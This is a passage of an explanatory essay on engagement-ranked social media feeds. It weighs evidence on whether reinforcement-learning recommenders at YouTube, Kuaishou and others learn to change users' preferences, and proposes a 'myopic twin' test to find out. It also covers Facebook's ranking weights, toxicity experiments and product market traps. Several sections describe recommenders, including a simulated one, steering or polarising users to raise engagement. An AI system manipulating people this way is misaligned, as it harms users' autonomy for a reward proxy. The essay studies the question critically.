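| Pinterest | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.14% to +0.36% | Rankers without the later rewards |

Only some of these gains come from looking ahead. In YouTube's REINFORCE test, the reward covered the same 4-to-10-hour window for both groups, and the 0.85% gain came from training the system to choose a good page of videos instead of the single best video. Kuaishou's test changed the whole learning method, so its gain can't be attributed to looking ahead alone. Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of looking ahead in a simulation built from Kuaishou data. Counting future sessions as well as the current one cut the average time before simulated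 users returned from 2.001 days to 1.961.

Systems trained with reinforcement learning don't necessarily optimise for the long term either. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that two recent examples, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match an existing ranking model instead of optimising long-term reward. The paper's music recommender does plan ahead, by simulating how a listener would respond to several future songs, but it was tested only on recorded data.

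### Whether these designs could reward changing people

YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours is long enough to credit a video for keeping someone watching all evening, but not for a change in political views that took weeks to affect viewing. Kuaishou's horizon is longer. For someone who opens the app once a day, a session two weeks away still counts about half as much as the next one. If each step were a session, Kuaishou's figure of 0.95 would be above the threshold of about 0.83 in the earlier example of a recommender that gives up clicks to change a user.

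The learning method also limits what a system can discover. SlateQ's live version estimated how much engagement would follow a video if the existing recommender chose everything afterwards. It could learn that a video leads to more viewing later, but it couldn't plan a sequence of videos, as the simulated recommender did when it polarised its users and then satisfied them. Such a sequence could still develop over several rounds of retraining, because each new model learns from the feeds its predecessor produced. Kuaishou's system has cruder controls, which can favour videos that people are likely to comment on but can't select a video for its effect on someone's opinions.

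Facebook's engineers built a tool that checks for something very close to an instrumental control incentive. Before training, it looks for at least one recorded feature of the user that both depends on the system's actions and predicts reward. If there isn't one, the problem fails the check, because planning ahead would be pointless. As a commenter on zdgroff's 2021 post observed, whether the notification system had an incentive to change preferences depends on what those features were. Gauci and colleagues don't list them. A count of notifications already sent that day would be harmless, but a measure of the user's interests might not be.

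These designs could therefore reveal an incentive to change users, at least over hours or days. The published results can't show whether the systems acted on it, because they report engagement and not changes in people's tastes.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) quotes Minmin Chen, a YouTube researcher and lead author on the REINFORCE paper, telling a conference that "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Although this sounds like an admission, it could mean no more than getting users to watch something unfamiliar, because a user's state in that paper is a list of numbers that summarises their history and changes with every video they watch. A YouTube spokesman told the newspaper that the aim was to correct a bias towards popular videos. The paper partly supports his account, since one of its corrections nearly tripled the share of proposals from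 outside the videos the system had favoured most.

The newspaper also reports that Google's researchers wanted the change because, according to current and former employees, the earlier system kept people in narrow niches until they got bored. Pinterest has a similar aim. It doubles the training weight of an image that a user engages with if the image is unlike all their known interests. In an A/B test, this raised the share of weekly users who pursued two or more interests by 0.18%. Deliberately broadening what people do so that they keep coming back fits Russell's account of changing users to gain engagement, but it is the opposite of the narrowing he describes.

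### How A/B tests can favour changed users

A company can also select recommenders that change their users, even if it doesn't train any model to look ahead. Suppose a new version of a feed lowers viewing time by 1% in its first week, because it shows people things they don't yet like. As their habits change, viewing time matches the old version's in the second week, then exceeds it by 1% in the third and 2% in the fourth. The company would reject the new version after a one-week test, but launch it after a four-week test, which would show an average gain of 0.5%.

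Tests on real users do detect slow effects. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, that rewarded the ranker for images people would save and come back to. The increase in return visits was larger when counted over seven days than on the same day alone. People may have got into the habit of returning, or they may have found better images to save. The company benefits either way, and its main measures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

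Pinterest deliberately looks for early signs of changed behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and searched for actions that preceded a rise to at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users made the change. Actions that predicted it became candidates for rewards in the ranking formula. The prediction is only moderately accurate, and it doesn't establish a cause, since someone who has just started planning a wedding might both save more images and visit more often. Still, the engineers were choosing which actions to reward partly because those actions were associated with people becoming heavier users.

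Long tests can also expose harm. Pinterest launched a penalty for images that people opened and left within a second, and total engagement on the home feed improved. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were engaging and returning less, a decline that the average did not show. The losses disappeared after the company set a different threshold for those users.

Even a company that checks carefully may miss gradual change, because each test compares a new version with the one before it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is why the gains from YouTube's successive improvements can't simply be added together. Similarly, twenty launches could each shift users' habits slightly, and no single test would measure the total shift. Measuring it would require keeping some users on an old version for years.

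### The simpler explanation

zdgroff, who started the 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users but doubted that existing ones had. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain might be lost in noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. A commenter called reallyeli preferred the simpler account, in which feeds show extreme content because people click on it and any change in them is a by-product.

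Someone replied that news channels seem to change their viewers, so a recommender that leads people to such channels could change people too. zdgroff answered that this takes prolonged exposure, so a feed would have to recommend many videos to have the same effect. The clicks on those videos would probably be worth far more to the system than any later change in the viewer.

This is a good reason to expect immediate clicks to explain most of what a feed shows, but it is weaker when two items are almost equally likely to be clicked. If one has a 30% chance of a click and the other 29.9%, a small effect on later behaviour is enough to determine which one the feed shows, and a feed makes many such choices.

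Noise is a stronger objection to the idea that a model learns to change people through its own reward than to the idea that a company selects such a model through large tests. Platforms can detect very small differences between large groups of people. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant 0.07% rise in watch time when 5% of YouTube's users received more varied recommendations. Training an individual model to change people is harder, because the training has to identify which of many recommendations caused a later change. Cai and colleagues note that news events, weekends and existing habits all affect when people return to an app. Chen and colleagues left out part of a correction for later recommendations because it would have made their estimates too erratic. When they allowed rare events more influence on training, watch time fell by 0.52%.

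When another commenter replied that selection needs no intention, reallyeli asked whether training would have produced the same model if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are, and guessed that it would, because the immediate clicks would be the same. Russell's claim requires that training would sometimes have produced a different model.

### Are extreme users easier to predict?

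There is very little evidence for premise 4, that some changed users bring more engagement because they are more predictable. When zdgroff asked for empirical evidence, the replies included a video, anecdotes about cable news, and the example of Facebook's notification system, but no measurements of predictability.

The New York Times' account of Caleb Cain, a young man who moved to the far right while using YouTube, illustrates how hard such evidence is to interpret. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before, and most came from far-right channels. He may have watched more because his views had changed, but he had also started a job packing boxes, where he could play videos all day. Two years later he began watching left-wing creators and eventually rejected the far right, so his views were less settled than his 2016 viewing suggested.

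In the experiment with YouTube bots, the recommendations differed most from people's own choices for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. YouTube was deliberately holding back borderline content by then, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that these viewers were hard to predict.

Pinterest's data also fit poorly with the idea that one-sided users are the most valuable. Among people who had rarely visited, deep engagement with several kinds of content was one of the best signs that they would become regular users. Skimming many topics was a bad sign once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. This doesn't refute the premise, because someone with four strong interests may be just as easy to serve as someone with one. It is also weak evidence about political content.

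A recommender could gain engagement by changing its users without making them any more predictable. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on preference shifts, mention that a platform may have more material for some tastes than for others, or that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

### A test that could separate the explanations

zdgroff suggested testing whether people who had used a recommender became more predictable than people who hadn't. That would show whether feeds have the effect, but not whether an algorithm had learned to use it. For that, reallyeli proposed offering the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on but that polarises those who do.

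Comparing the recommender with a myopic twin would make this test much stronger. The twin would have the same network, inputs and training data, and would differ only in ignoring future reward. Suppose item A has a 30% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged, with a 30% chance of clicking on each of the next ten recommendations. Item B has a 20% chance of a click but makes the user easier to predict, which raises the later chances to 32%. A is worth 0.3 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.3 expected clicks, and B is worth 0.2 + 10 × 0.32 = 3.4. The myopic twin should therefore choose A, while a long-horizon recommender that has learned about the effect should choose B.

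A platform could run the test in three steps:

1. Show some items to users at random, and use a forecasting model that is no longer being updated to find items like B. Random display matters because otherwise the people who saw an item would already have been the ones most likely to want it.
2. Find a second set of items that also get few immediate clicks and bring people back later, but don't make them more predictable. An unusually good documentary might be one.
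3. Give both recommenders the same user histories and the same candidates, and count how often each chooses items from the two sets.

If the long-horizon recommender chose neither set more often than its twin, immediate clicks would be enough to explain its behaviour. If it favoured only the second set, it would be optimising for later engagement, but by some means other than making users predictable. That result is plausible. In Ie and colleagues' simulations, the best long-horizon recommender got 5% more engagement per session than the myopic one, mainly by recommending better items, which kept simulated users in the session longer. Only a preference for items like B would support Russell's claim.

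The forecasts in the first step would have to leave out obvious follow-ups, such as other videos from a channel the user has just discovered. The platform could instead test how well it predicts the user's choices among unrelated videos weeks later.

Comparing twins would also miss any selection through A/B tests, since both twins could descend from versions that had won such tests. A company could look for this selection by checking whether the winning versions in its past experiments had left people easier to predict than the losing ones.

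Outsiders can't do most of this, because they would need records of what each person was shown and ignored, old versions of the models, and the results of years of experiments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calls the companies' public documentation of their algorithms minimal. YouTube officials told The New York Times that internal tests showed the recommender steering viewers of extreme videos towards more moderate ones, but declined to share the data. Even insiders may lack some of the records. Chen and colleagues had to estimate how likely YouTube's earlier systems had been to recommend each video, because they couldn't log it directly. *KuaiRand* is a partial substitute for the first step, because it includes videos that Kuaishou showed to people at random.

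Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and they tested their own method only on simulated users. SlateQ's three-week trial on YouTube came closest to comparing two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they optimise. Ie and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a long-horizon recommender, while everyone else had a myopic one with the same network structure and inputs. They reported that users given the long-horizon recommender spent more time watching, but they did not report which videos the two systems chose differently or whether users had become easier to predict.

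## Why platforms keep ranking by engagement

Engagement is a poor measure of what users want, even if no deployed recommender has learned to change them. Platforms' own staff have warned of this for years, and platforms have adjusted their formulas in response, but most large ones still rank mainly by predicted engagement. The obvious reason is advertising income, but there are others, some of which would hinder even a company that wanted to change.

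### How time becomes money

Meta earns substantially all of its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators. That income is roughly the product of four things:

advertising revenue = daily users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

Users spend more hours on a platform when its feed is more engaging. This also gives the company a longer record of what each person responds to, which can help it choose ads and charge more for them.

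For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. It had 3% more daily users, showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more per ad. Each daily user therefore saw about 7% more ads, either because people spent longer on the apps or because Meta showed more ads per hour. The company credits part of its extra advertising revenue to stronger engagement. A year earlier, Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% that quarter.

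Meta's revenue for the quarter was about $17.75 per daily user, or 19 cents a day. Advertisers pay this, so a user who enjoyed scrolling earns Meta no more than one who regretted it and saw the same ads, unless enjoyment makes people more likely to return. A change to the feed that cut revenue by 1% would cost Meta about $650 million a quarter.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured what platforms might lose by showing people less hostility. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The extension treated text as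 toxic if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

People in that group spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer ads there. Across the three platforms, an index of time, clicks, posts and other engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect that was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube. The recommenders kept selecting as much toxic material for these users as before, so the fall came from hiding that material, not from a change in what the recommenders selected.

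The extension itself might have put people off by delaying what they saw. The researchers' pilot evidence suggested that it had not, and they registered a further trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026), to check.

Less engagement could mean that users missed something they valued. To test this, the researchers showed posts of varying toxicity to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts, reasoning that people demand more for unpleasant work. Participants wanted more money after seeing some toxic posts but not others. As premise 2 would predict, toxicity attracted clicks without reliably making the reading more pleasant, and a platform that removed it would still lose those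 clicks.

### What a short test can detect

A company interested only in profit might accept that loss if a more pleasant feed kept people from quitting. But the benefit would be hard to detect with its usual tests.

In a made-up example, a change to the feed cuts viewing time by 1% immediately but lowers the share of users who quit each year from 10% to 9.5%. If those rates hold, the average user stays for about 10.5 years instead of 10, and total viewing per user rises by about 4%. If the company runs an A/B test with a million people in each group, it will normally see the 1% loss clearly within a week. In that week, about 2,020 people quit the old feed and 1,920 quit the new one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The company sees a clear loss and no clear gain, so it rejects a change that would have made it more money.

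A year-long test would show clearly that fewer people quit the new feed, since 100,000 would quit the old one and 95,000 the new one. But a team that tests new ideas every week can't wait a year for each answer. Regret and lost sleep are even harder to measure because the logs don't record them directly. The company has to ask people about them, while it can record every click at almost no cost.

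Testing on individuals also misses harms and benefits that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) cites a nationwide Facebook experiment in the United States in which the effect on society was more than five times the effect on individuals. Hostility may spread too, since the people who saw fewer toxic posts in Beknazar-Yuzbashev's experiment also wrote less toxic posts. An A/B test would miss much of the benefit to their friends, just as the field experiments missed how ranking affects what people post.

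### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one reason Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

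Facebook also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a decline in comments, likes and shares through 2017. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied them before leaving the company.

Facebook measured the success of the new ranking in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. An angry comment counted as much as a friendly one, a weakness that Epstein and colleagues later suspected in X's treatment of replies.

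*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reports that in 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. An employee warned early on that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam and clickbait. After the 2018 change, company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

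Facebook's decisions about proposed fixes depended partly on how much they would reduce engagement. Data scientists traced some of the trouble to a rule that promoted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. In the spring of 2020, Facebook weakened the rule for posts about health and civic matters, after tests suggested that this would reduce the spread of false content. Staff then proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't want to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure to make the feed healthier, but then used it as a reason to reject this change.

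Facebook reduced the angry emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their overall activity didn't fall. For about three years, the company had worried that reducing such content would also reduce activity.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the original weights. It argues that an emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a like because people choose emoji less often, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That ratio is a good reason to doubt that the weights made the feed angrier overall. But posts that drew a lot of anger still gained from the weights, and those were the posts that worried Facebook's staff.

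Executives also resisted change for reasons other than engagement. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a proposal to limit the influence of hyperactive users, whose posts tended to be more partisan. Some executives thought such efforts were paternalistic, or feared they would affect conservatives most. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%. Eli Pariser, a campaigner for healthier online spaces who had spoken to Facebook officials, said their interest in reform faded after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when they came to feel the press would hate them whatever they did.

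Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the 2021 report by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. His point is fair, and the experiments on Facebook in 2020 didn't find that switching off its ranking reduced polarisation. But the staff had made a narrower claim, about which posts the ranking spread and how publishers responded. Facebook partly acted on that claim in August 2021, when it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

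### Publishers and parties that depend on the ranking

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that under the new ranking, BuzzFeed's most divisive material was going viral while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. He cited a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If half of those comments counted as substantial, that half earned as many points as 240,000 likes.

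Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt they had to make bad content or see their work do poorly. Political parties faced the same choice. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report from 2019 in which a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the party may have had other reasons to attack its opponents. But the admission was unflattering, and Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from other parties.

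These publishers and parties behaved much as the theory of creator competition predicts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* treats this incentive to produce and spread divisive content as a more important route to conflict than filter bubbles, for which it finds little support.

Creators who have adapted to the ranking can lose out when it changes, because a publisher that has hired writers for the posts that rank well can't easily replace them. Upworthy's collapse, at around the time Facebook began to penalise clickbait, may be an example. Even creators who dislike what the ranking rewards may be unable to stop producing it, because a publisher loses its place in the feed to competitors if it alone switches to calmer posts.

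Ordinary users can get stuck in a similar way. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models a platform where some people post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. When enough of them do this, their real opinion disappears from the platform, and they see more posts they disagree with. On heated subjects, they can end up worse off than if everyone had been sincere. Each of them still does better by posting the popular opinion, so no one has a reason to stop first.

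### What rivals did after TikTok's growth

TikTok built its feed around recommended videos, mostly from people the viewer doesn't follow. In its 2026 filing, Meta told investors that competitors such as TikTok had reduced some users' engagement with its products, and that it still faced this competition, particularly for younger users. Meta responded with Reels, a short-video format, and what it calls a discovery engine, which uses AI to recommend content. YouTube introduced its own short-video format, Shorts.

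Meta promoted Reels even though it brings in advertising money at a lower rate than the company's older formats. Meta expects this gap to continue for the foreseeable future. Promoting Reels can reduce income in the short term, but it makes sense if people would otherwise spend that time on TikTok. By late 2025, Reels was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $50 billion, and time spent on Instagram video had grown by more than 30% in a year.

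The change also made platforms more dependent on predicting engagement. A feed of friends' posts can rely on users' choices of whom to follow, but users haven't chosen the strangers whose videos they are shown, so the system has to use behaviour or surveys to infer what each person might want.

Competition could in principle favour a feed that people like better. But platforms compete for time, and one that makes its feed calmer may lose some of its users' time to competitors. In the toxic-content experiment, when the extension made Facebook, X and YouTube less engaging, users spent more time on other social media, such as Reddit.

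### Users who stay because everyone else does

More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day, and they can leave if they dislike them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's use of a platform is good evidence that it benefits them. They first asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. They therefore had little reason to exaggerate.

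The researchers then changed what everyone else would do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for people who already used each platform:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves and other participants are asked to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
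| All participants at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since a platform is less useful with fewer friends on it. The last row is surprising because the average TikTok user would have paid for everyone to leave, despite wanting to be paid to leave on their own.

The two answers are consistent because being off TikTok is worse when everyone else is still on it. Over four weeks, the average user values staying on TikTok at $55 more than being the only one to leave, but $24 less than having everybody leave. Being off TikTok while everyone else uses it is therefore $79 worse than being off it when nobody does. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist.

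When a student opens TikTok, that shows only that they prefer using it to being left out. The student can't choose between a campus with TikTok and one without it, so continued use can't show which is better. This differs from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive self, because students who use TikTok to avoid being left out may have perfect self-control.

Students who didn't use the platforms were even more eager to get rid of them. Of these students, 83% would have paid to have TikTok deactivated across campus, and 56% would have paid for the same with Instagram. Among users who wanted everyone to leave together, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. For comparison, the researchers asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

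The evidence is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence, so the $6 reflects strong feelings among a minority. Among TikTok users, 60% valued a collective four-week break, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted only a temporary rest, perhaps during exams. College students may also feel social pressure more than older people do.

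The experiment also doesn't show that engagement ranking creates the trap, since a chronological Instagram could be one too if everyone's friends were on it. But the trap weakens a check on engagement ranking, which is that users can leave. If people mind being left out enough, a feed can get considerably worse before they leave, and the company will see little sign of the decline in its user numbers.

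### The case that companies already look further ahead

Defenders of the platforms can reply that no sensible company would annoy its users for one quarter's advertising revenue. Meta warns investors that it may lose users who don't find its products useful, reliable and trustworthy, and that other social networks have lost their audiences, sometimes very quickly. It lists concerns about well-being among the possible causes. It also says it has based some product decisions on young adults' long-term experience, even though these may not favour engagement in the near term. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so impatient shareholders can't overrule him.

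Companies have made changes that reduced engagement or risked reducing it. YouTube trained its recommender on star ratings as well as watch time, and Facebook made the 2018 change expecting people to spend less time on the site. These decisions are hard to explain if executives only maximise clicks.

They show that platforms look beyond raw engagement, but a company that plans for the long term usually still wants people to return. That serves users only to the extent that they leave when the product is bad for them, and the students' answers suggest that many wouldn't. Facebook's record also fits a limited willingness to give up short-term engagement. It removed the weight on angry reactions, which turned out not to reduce activity, but held back a broader change to reshares that threatened its main measure.

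### If one company changed its objective alone

A company acting alone could address its internal obstacles by running longer tests, surveying more users, and no longer judging ranking teams by a measure that their fixes are likely to lower. Meta could also afford to lose some revenue. Without a legal settlement charge, its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $22.9 billion, or about 35% of revenue.

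A platform that stopped ranking by engagement would still give up advertising income and lose some of its users' time to competitors. Creators would respond, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party did in 2018, but only as far as the platform mattered to them. Someone who posts the same video on three platforms has little reason to make it calmer when only one of them changes its ranking.

The collective trap would remain too, since students would still fear missing their friends' posts. But the trap would help the company in one way, because people who use Instagram to keep up with friends wouldn't leave at once if the feed became less gripping. A large platform therefore has more room to experiment than its warnings about competition suggest. Small platforms have less room because their users can do without them.

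In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps as part of a settlement with American states, and it published an open letter calling on YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures, as TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports. Meta may have worried that teenagers would move to apps without limits, but the letter is weak evidence of how many users it expected to lose, because any company under new restrictions would like its competitors to share them.

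## Ranking by other signals and what it costs

When a platform stops ranking by engagement, its users spend less time on it, but how much less depends on what it uses instead. A chronological feed causes a large drop. In the 2020 election experiment on Meta's platforms, it cut people's time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

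Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected these figures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after the workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, where academics met staff from seven large platforms. They favour keeping engagement predictions and adding other signals, above all surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality. Platforms can also give users controls, such as a button to see less of something.

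### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. But a feed may have to choose among 1,500 posts each time someone opens it, and the user has answered questions about almost none of them. The platform therefore has to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. The prediction then becomes another term in the formula:

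score = engagement score + weight × predicted chance of a good answer

These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If answers follow a bell curve and the platform picks the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers, users will rate those posts about 0.35 standard deviations above the average post. If the platform knew users' answers exactly, the figure would be about 1.75. Milli and colleagues reranked tweets using people's actual answers, so a platform that has to predict them should expect a much smaller improvement.

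A weak model also makes similar predictions for most posts, so its predictions need a large weight to change the order. This table adds invented survey predictions to the three posts from the earlier ranking formula example.

| Post | Engagement score | Predicted chance of "worth my time" | Total if the survey weighs 1 | Total if it weighs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 2.15 |
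| Article on local schools | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| Insulting political post | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.95 |

The insulting post stays on top with a weight of 1 and drops to last place with a weight of 3. At the higher weight, though, the platform relies heavily on a poor forecast.

The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants found that people seldom choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has used a lopsided scale that runs from "not good" through three levels of good to "absolutely outstanding", which lets satisfied viewers show how satisfied they are.

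Quality scores are easier to use because each item has the same score for every reader. Paid raters assign some scores, and software trained on human judgments assigns others. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. The mix of people who respond can also indicate quality. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments tended to be much better if they drew engagement from across the political spectrum.

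### Short-term losses and long-term retention

Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Two tests on platforms' own systems suggest that using quality scores in ranking can raise retention while lowering engagement.

Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than for users without the change.

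Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. These are therefore real examples of the problem with short A/B tests, although both companies ran the longer test that revealed it.

The Facebook result may not extend to hostile political posts. The quality terms that mattered most in that result were those against clickbait and against sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Readers quickly notice when such links disappoint them, but someone who enjoys an angry argument may keep coming back.

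There is less evidence for surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though not all did. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. Outsiders can't check the private results, and much of what is public about Facebook comes from leaked documents.

Even large changes to ranking seldom have a measurable effect on how people feel about their lives. Facebook's 2018 change to favour "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users Facebook had kept off it for six months. A company that requires proof of happier users before changing its feed may therefore never change it.

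### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can build feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose feeds made by other people. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, published in May 2026, describes an experiment on Bluesky by William Brady and colleagues. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, surveyed them weekly and analysed roughly 20 million posts.

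The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and the second was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", ranked posts lower if they were likely to be toxic or came from people who post very heavily, and higher if they were likely to lead to constructive discussion. It is based on the observation that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

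Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's disapproval of toxic posts more accurately. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

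That last result is encouraging, but a platform would need to know whether greater enjoyment keeps people coming back. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. On Facebook and Twitter, engagement ranking makes people use the service more, so the researchers' version may have been less engaging than a commercial one, and easier for other rankings to match. Bluesky's users also lean left.

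### Moving hostile posts down the feed on X

On platforms that don't allow custom feeds, researchers can use a browser extension to rearrange posts after the platform has selected them and before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 and described the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a revised version in 2025.

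Their extension sent each person's ranked feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the researchers changed anything.

The 1,256 participants each took part in one of two experiments, both with their own control group. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension changed the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so they saw 23% more.

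Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States.

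Two degrees out of a hundred is still a small change, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. But the result supports premise 3, that feeds change their users. Other researchers found no change in the same outcome when they switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds. Removing one kind of post may work better than changing the whole order, because a chronological feed alters many things at once.

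The first version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, at least in the first week, although they responded at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see.

### Five rankers on three platforms

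A longer test suggests that the loss of engagement varies by platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also demoted toxic posts. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.

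Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Average daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X.

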